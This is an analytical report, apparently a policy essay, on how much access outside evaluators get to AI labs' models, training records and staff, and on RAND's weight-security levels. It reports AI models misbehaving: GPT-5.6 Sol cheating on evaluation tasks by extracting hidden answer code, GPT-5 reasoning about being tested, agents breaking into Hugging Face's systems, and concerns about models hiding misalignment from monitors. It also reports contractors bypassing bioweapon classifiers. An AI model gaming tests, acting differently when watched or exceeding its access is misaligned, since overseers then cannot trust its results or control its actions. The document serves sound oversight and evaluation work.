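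Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, and none of these results measures how much that access would help outside evaluators. To measure that, someone could plant a flaw in a model and ask several teams to find it, giving some teams more access than others. The experiment would have to vary one kind of access at a time, because if the successful teams had both activations and training records, the records alone might explain their success. With only three or four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result.

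### The case against white-box access by default

Deeper access makes a model easier to copy. With activations and gradients, an evaluator might recover some of its parameters, according to Charnock and colleagues. Listing which items are safe to share is also hard. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of a model's weights would pose little risk, whereas sharing the product of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate. Evaluators who fine-tune models or test classifiers also learn how to defeat safeguards, and their notes would be useful to an attacker.

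De facto white-box access, on the company's own servers, reduces these risks. In one form that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. A company can also bring auditors on site, as nuclear facilities do with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. Casper and colleagues argue that the risk of know-how reaching competitors may be greater from a company's own employees than from auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

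These arrangements are not yet routine. Casper and colleagues say that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open research problem. Charnock and colleagues say that secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let outsiders analyse a model without seeing it, still require every party to be online at the same time. Setting up any of these safeguards also takes staff time, and those who know how may be busy preparing the model for release.

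Evaluators are also limited by their methods. Casper and colleagues concede that tools for interpreting activations are imperfect and that nobody has managed to analyze a network's workings thoroughly at scale. An evaluator could spend a week studying activations and learn little she can rely on. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code than for weights, because most of what a model has learned is in its weights.

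Other resources may matter more than access to internals when an evaluator wants to know what a model can do. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget in a set of cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with access to activations but only a small computing budget could badly underestimate such a model. White-box access, meaning access to internals, seems most useful for finding out how a model would behave when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

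### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward an objective the evaluator defines, full access to classifiers |
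| Training data | Topics and sources excluded, hazardous topics included, subjects of fine-tuning | Nothing | Detailed contents, how staff selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | Standing instructions, available tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
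| Safeguards | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, staff access rules |
| Testing time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose abilities have changed dramatically, or one whose release depends on the evaluation. They think companies could already provide AL2 without significant security risk.

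The labels are less precise than the lists. The paper describes AL1 as giving evaluators minimal information and too little time to design or repeat tests, but its list for AL1 includes the design of the company's filters and at least 20 business days. If a contract specified only "AL1", the two sides could interpret it differently, so it would be safer to copy out the list.

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues identify three standards in the code that could count as appropriate and match each to a level: best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2, and more innovative methods to AL3. The European Commission (2025) defines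 the state of the art in the code's glossary as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

A weakness of this reading is that it bases what companies should do partly on what they already do, so the standard for best practice would fall if every company gave evaluators less access. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning in AL2 because companies have offered it before, and activations in AL3 because no outside evaluator of a closed model seemed to have had access to them.

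Other parts of the code may require more access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, for drawing out a model's abilities, and to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. A company that relied on an outside evaluation with only AL1 access might struggle to show it had met this standard. Apollo points to another passage, on access for in-house evaluators, which includes activations and gradients where appropriate. It wants official guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement.

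### GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluations of two OpenAI models show how much an outsider can conclude in practice. In 2025, METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5, with all the background information it asked for and access to reasoning text in some of its tests, according to OpenAI's report on the model. Three weeks is about 15 business days, which is less testing time than in any of the three levels.

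METR used another model to check 789 GPT-5 test runs for signs of deliberate underperformance and found no clear evidence. People who read some of the runs saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach according to the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified the exact test, and in others it guessed wrong. METR also relied on assertions from OpenAI, including that the company hadn't trained the model in a way that directly encouraged it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. An evaluator can't verify such statements by querying a model.

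METR nevertheless thought it unlikely that GPT-5 could sabotage AI development or greatly speed it up. It could reach this conclusion with limited access because the model seemed far from dangerous. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 15 minutes, a length known as the model's time horizon. Even if the tests had somewhat understated the model's abilities, the conclusion would probably have held. METR expected to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including fine-tuning, as models came closer to being dangerous.

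METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had provided the final model, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning text, a guide to the software that runs the model as an agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This was deeper access than a customer gets, but METR did not mention activations or fine-tuning, so it was well short of white-box access.

The evaluation didn't produce a reliable time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave an estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. Discarding the cheating attempts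 gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

Activations and weights might have helped METR understand why the model cheated, but METR still wouldn't have known how to score the attempts. It needed tasks that were long enough and that the model couldn't complete by cheating. The problem had already appeared with GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that disqualifying the cheating reduced METR's estimate for that model from about 13 hours to about 6.

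METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI shared. The failed measurement made METR more dependent on evidence from the company whose model it was evaluating.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. It says evaluators can't determine whether this has happened with a conventional test before release, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems. For this question, training records and the results of internal monitoring are probably at least as important as the model's internals. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement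 with METR is an attempt to provide such access.

The terms of the evaluation also limited what METR could promise its readers. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says both sides informally understood that this review was only to check for confidential material, and that it didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for such work, which removes one source of pressure but doesn't give it the right to publish.

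### What EU regulators can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. It doesn't need the developer's consent. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The developer can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

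This is targeted access, and its usual weakness is that the Commission has to describe what it wants. In the earlier example of false test reports, it could ask for records of every training run in which a model falsely claimed to have passed a test. The records it received should include those for run 15, but only if the company had recorded the problem and read the request fairly.

*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, or lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can be used to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set the period for providing access. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the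 developer about its internal tests and safeguards, which could help the office decide what to ask for.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. It may also extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission must specify the technical means, components and conditions in each decision, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

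The law therefore allows very broad access but requires the Commission to justify it by a purpose, so how much it can demand depends on how it defines that purpose. To test whether fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability, it needs a version of the model it can fine-tune and enough computing time. An investigation into whether a company could lose control of a model might justify employee-level access to a whole system. Unlike Anthropic's agreement with METR, the regulation doesn't exclude model architecture, and it protects trade secrets mainly through the experts' duty of confidentiality. The Commission might have to request staff messages under Article 91, because Article 92 concerns access to a model.

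The Commission can also require a developer to stop logging the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could use the logs to learn which tests the Commission runs and train its next model to pass them. But Charnock and colleagues recommend such logs as a safeguard against leaks and misuse, so if the developer stops keeping them, the Commission will need its own record of what its experts did.

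## How does employee-level access for evaluators compare with targeted access?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access close to that of its own risk teams. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each covering a defined set of questions. The argument since then has mostly been about whether OpenAI's agreements keep its promise.

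### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch reporting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging that his company would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

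This would have been a large change. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in the system cards it publishes alongside its models, and OpenAI decided what was relevant.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that useful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Apollo says nobody could have caught this by testing a finished model, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs and how staff respond to a warning.

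OpenAI published its own expectations for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included four areas to assess and seven principles for the work, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay for flaws that attackers could exploit. The delay is harder to defend when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because publishing that doesn't help attackers.

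Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. To judge a model's risks, readers may need information that the company regards as crucial intellectual property. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement the next day.

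### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside access. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The top tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

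The lowest tier therefore limits both what evaluators can see and how freely they can publish, but these restrictions need not go together. A company could let an evaluator who has seen ten documents publish her conclusions as freely as one who has seen ten thousand, and it would have fewer secrets to check for.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Its six employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

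Press accounts differ on whether the exceptions for customer data, privileged information and model architecture limit what METR can read or only what it can publish. Reuters describes them as off limits, whereas UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe much the same categories as material that Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. Both accounts could be true. A document that METR can read but not quote can still change its conclusions, but if METR can't read the document, nobody outside Anthropic will know whether it would have changed them.

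SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will then consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights. This lets Anthropic see how an evaluator handles a few sensitive documents before deciding whether to share more.

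Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had already named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the AI company, and that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. But Reuters later reported that all of Anthropic's partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access. The term "embedded" therefore seems to indicate where evaluators work more reliably than how much access they have.

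### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which builds tools for interpreting models' internals). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor receives access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is close to a definition of targeted access.

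Apollo has the largest of the assessments whose size is public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
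- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason its way toward subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

For this work, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, and records of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It can also query versions of a model from partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

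Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). For six weeks from early December, Transluce will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two organisations also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

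METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and can choose its priorities and experiments within those bounds. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope for the training run was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR's October proposal called for a broad survey of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend) and also covered internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

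The largest run is a sensible place to start, since new behaviour may well appear there first. But METR won't be able to tell from one run how common a problem is across the company. If false test reports first appeared in a smaller run that the company abandoned, as in the example of run 15, the assessment would not cover them.

Goodfire's agreement resembles technical help more than an audit. The company's researchers will use its tools to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

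### Terms compared

The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic to the two OpenAI agreements whose published terms are most detailed. It draws on Reuters, both UA.News summaries, Mother Jones, thezvi and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Embedded staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | No end date in press reports | Four months | Six weeks |
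| Systems | Internal tools and systems roughly equal to those of the risk teams | Code, data, training records and checkpoints relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects them; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
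| Questions | METR assesses models, safety practices and risk management | Four agreed claims about subversion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
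| Funding | METR takes no payment for risk assessments; Anthropic supplies equipment | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

Apollo has as many people as METR. The three assessors in the table all have some freedom to publish conclusions that the company dislikes. The OpenAI agreements put much tighter limits on what the assessors can look at and whom they can talk to.

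Transluce's publication limit may be a serious one. Apollo argued in September that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but fail on the internal one, it can publish only the results for the released models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

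The committee appears to have some authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring, cites testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. The coalition notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee made these requests. It is useful to report a secret finding to a committee that can delay a model, but outsiders can't check how the committee responds.

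### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose the company in the run 15 example had such a rule, and the engineer told the outside researcher about the false reports she had seen there. The researcher would ask the company to confirm that the run took place and that the engineer had noticed the problem. If it did, the researcher could publish both facts and cite the company, which is better evidence than an unnamed employee's recollection. If it declined, she would need the training logs or the message thread, and a grant that covered only later runs would give her neither. She could report only that the company had declined to confirm something, and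 her readers couldn't tell whether the engineer was mistaken, the information was confidential or the company was embarrassed.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and speculate about other teams' work, and a careless remark could end up in a public report as a finding. The rule does less damage when evaluators can search the company's records, because they can confirm most things themselves. Apollo has limited access to records, so it will depend more on attestation than METR would under the same rule at Anthropic.

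The rule may also discourage people from talking. A request for attestation reveals to the company what someone said, and if the company approved only a few interviewees, it can probably guess who said it. Other employees can't easily approach the assessors in confidence either. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would have avoided both problems.

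### The dispute over Altman's promise

Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they have missed. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

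The critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they see it as a retreat from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

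Neither account settles whether the dismissals were fair, and thezvi takes no position. The three may have broken a reasonable rule and still be right about the agreements. Balesni may have a grievance, but the terms that OpenAI and its assessors published largely support what he says about access. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could also affect the assessments, because employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outsiders may tell Apollo less.

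OpenAI defends its protocols as balancing deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the assessments' independence. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment that several AI companies signed in September. thezvi thinks it is telling that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's promise.

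Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has a better case that the limits are reasonable. It chose four organisations with different expertise, whereas Anthropic has given its widest access to only one. A first phase with clear questions may also produce findings sooner than an open-ended one.

The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had agreed to much broader terms a month earlier without any standards. Confidentiality could justify keeping assessors out of some Slack channels, such as those about customers or personnel, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping them out of channels where staff discuss the training runs and tests being assessed.

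### What evaluators have found with less access

METR's earlier work shows that targeted access can produce unwelcome findings. METR relied on documents and written answers to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

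Short exercises on particular systems have also worked. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

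METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies with less access to each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning during a one-month assessment. They also shared non-public evidence about how they control AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's summary, which backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report but had no editorial control over the report.

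METR added that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they learn more from its statement than they would from blacked-out text alone. Apollo and Transluce have secured similar rights to explain how redactions affect their findings.

In all these projects, METR could define its questions in advance, such as whether an argument supports its conclusion or whether someone can get past a monitor. Broad access would probably have added little to the monitoring exercises. It is more useful for finding out whether a company quietly made exceptions to its safety rules, because the evidence could be anywhere.

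### What six people can read

Evaluators with employee-level access may receive more material than they have time to examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He says they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with an employee's volume of internal reviews, training records and incident reports, while also having to design their own tests. He has seen auditors of large computer systems produce real findings in the areas they reached and give false assurance about the rest.

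Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a company's staff produce 10,000 relevant documents and message threads in a month, and the evaluators read 200 of them, chosen at random. They have read 2%. If a problem left traces in *k* threads, the chance that they see at least one is approximately:

1 − 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>

If evaluators chose threads at random, this chance would be about 45% for a widespread problem that appears in 30 threads and only 6% for one that appears in three. In practice, they would search for keywords and follow references between documents, and a tip from an employee could take them straight to the right thread. Free access to staff may therefore improve their chances more than another few thousand documents would.

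They could also have AI agents do the reading. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, did this. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the company first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. The investigators' report says the volume of material forced them to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

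An AI agent that misses most relevant threads can still help if it reads all of them. In the invented example, suppose an agent reads all 10,000 threads and has a 30% chance of recognising each relevant one. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 66% chance of flagging at least one of the three threads that the evaluators would almost certainly miss. But its mistakes may not be independent, because an agent that doesn't understand the problem will probably overlook it every time. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the threads, the evaluators will have about 500 to check but time to read only 200.

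More time also makes a large difference. Three investigators with six days each on site have 18 working days between them, while six people working full time for four months have about 500. With that much more time, Apollo's targeted assessment could be far more thorough than the Hugging Face investigation, provided the evidence it needs falls within the agreed scope.

### Security and independence of the evaluators

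Wider access also makes evaluators a more attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from that year. In one, attackers stole an access key for publicly available models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was reached. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners, where model activity went beyond its intended boundaries because of a combination of test settings, controls and more capable models.

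These incidents are a good reason to keep sensitive work off evaluators' own computers, but a weaker reason to restrict what evaluators can see on company computers. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware, and OpenAI's protocols also call for a secure environment on its premises. With those precautions, the main remaining danger is that evaluators will misuse or carelessly repeat what they have learned.

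Money can compromise an evaluator in other ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report could therefore endanger a relationship worth far more than the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should serve as its embedded evaluator. Accenture seems to fail that test. It could still do useful technical work, but its conclusions would deserve less weight than those of an organisation with no such business.

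Goodfire raises a similar question. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down an offer of that size suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible future buyer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, but it could use that screening to keep out someone it finds difficult.

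METR is in a stronger position. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it accepts access and model usage from companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It could survive financially without either company's goodwill, but it couldn't do this kind of work.

### The bank-examiner comparison

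Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison explains well why presence matters, since an inspector who is there all year can follow decisions as people make them, learn whom to ask, and notice when an explanation changes. Someone who visits for six days has to reconstruct all this from records.

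Bank examiners have legal power that METR lacks. An examiner works for a public authority that can compel the bank to produce records, order it to change its practices and penalise it if it refuses. The bank can't pick a more agreeable examiner. Anthropic invited METR, which has no authority to make it hand over a document or delay a model. METR's main sanction is to publish what it found and what it wasn't able to see. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are closer to an examiner's, but they cover evaluations of particular models, not a permanent presence.

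METR can publish its assessment of Anthropic, whereas bank regulators generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. METR can't act on a problem itself, but publishing its assessment gives investors, customers and legislators a chance to do so.

Krell thinks Anthropic's arrangement also compares poorly with bank supervision on scale. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate, and supervisors have had decades to work out what to examine. He wants Anthropic to embed more evaluators as its models become more capable. Rotating them, which Leicht also suggests, has the drawback that each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

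Examiners can also measure a bank against legal requirements, such as the minimum capital it must hold. Few comparable rules exist for what happens inside an AI company, so METR has to judge much of Anthropic's conduct against METR's own view of what is safe, or against policies that Anthropic wrote and can revise.

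## How much access should a laboratory's own staff have?

An outside evaluator with employee-level access can see only as much as employees can. Most employees don't need a model's weights. An engineer who builds a billing system never uses them, and a researcher who studies how a model behaves may only need to run it. It is harder to decide how much access to give people who do their jobs better with wide access, including safety staff who look for problems that other teams missed.

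### Why weights are the hardest case

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are so attractive to thieves. Weights are the product of all the computing power, data and technical ideas that went into training. By one estimate, training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computers to run the model on and its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

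If an employee steals even one copy of a model, the company can't switch it off. The company can dismiss the employee and cancel their password, but whoever holds the copy can still run it without filters or monitoring. Newer models will gradually reduce the copy's commercial value. But if the copy could help someone plan a cyberattack on the day of the theft, it can still do so years later.

Misuse of a model on the company's own servers is easier to stop. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software query a model, and used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models,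 without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It couldn't take back the answers the contractors had already received, but they couldn't get any more because nobody had taken the weights.

Their size makes weights easier to guard than other secrets in one respect. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or preventing a copy. An engineer can memorise the outline of an architecture, but would have to copy the weights to take them.

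### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of model weight security mostly use the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND defined after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers a system should usually stop, and RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks are needed to stop them.

| Level | Attackers | Staff access to weights |
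|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of each access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | The whole development team; researchers may copy weights to other company servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Limited numbers of people, through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | As SL3, with limits on output built into the hardware |
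| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in commercial use |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 is the first level designed to stop a company's own employees. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about the two lowest security levels (SL1 and SL2) and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

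### How a company restricts access to weights

A company first has to know where its weights are, because a thief could ignore a well-protected copy and take one from a forgotten server. At SL2 there may be copies on the internal network that nobody has tracked. At SL3 the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and commercial use, and employees can't add another location.

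Next, the company limits what each person can do with the weights. RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limits on output, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. Nobody has standing access, and permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

Most authorised users work through an interface that doesn't release the weights. A service for customers, for example, can take in text and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two functions. One runs the model on their input and returns the results from its final layer. The other takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the input. Such functions need careful design, because an employee could copy every weight by repeatedly calling one that returned a single weight on request.

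At least two people must approve any change to security-critical code. An employee needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, to make a complete copy, for example for a new data centre. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they happen, which RAND concedes may cause significant delay.

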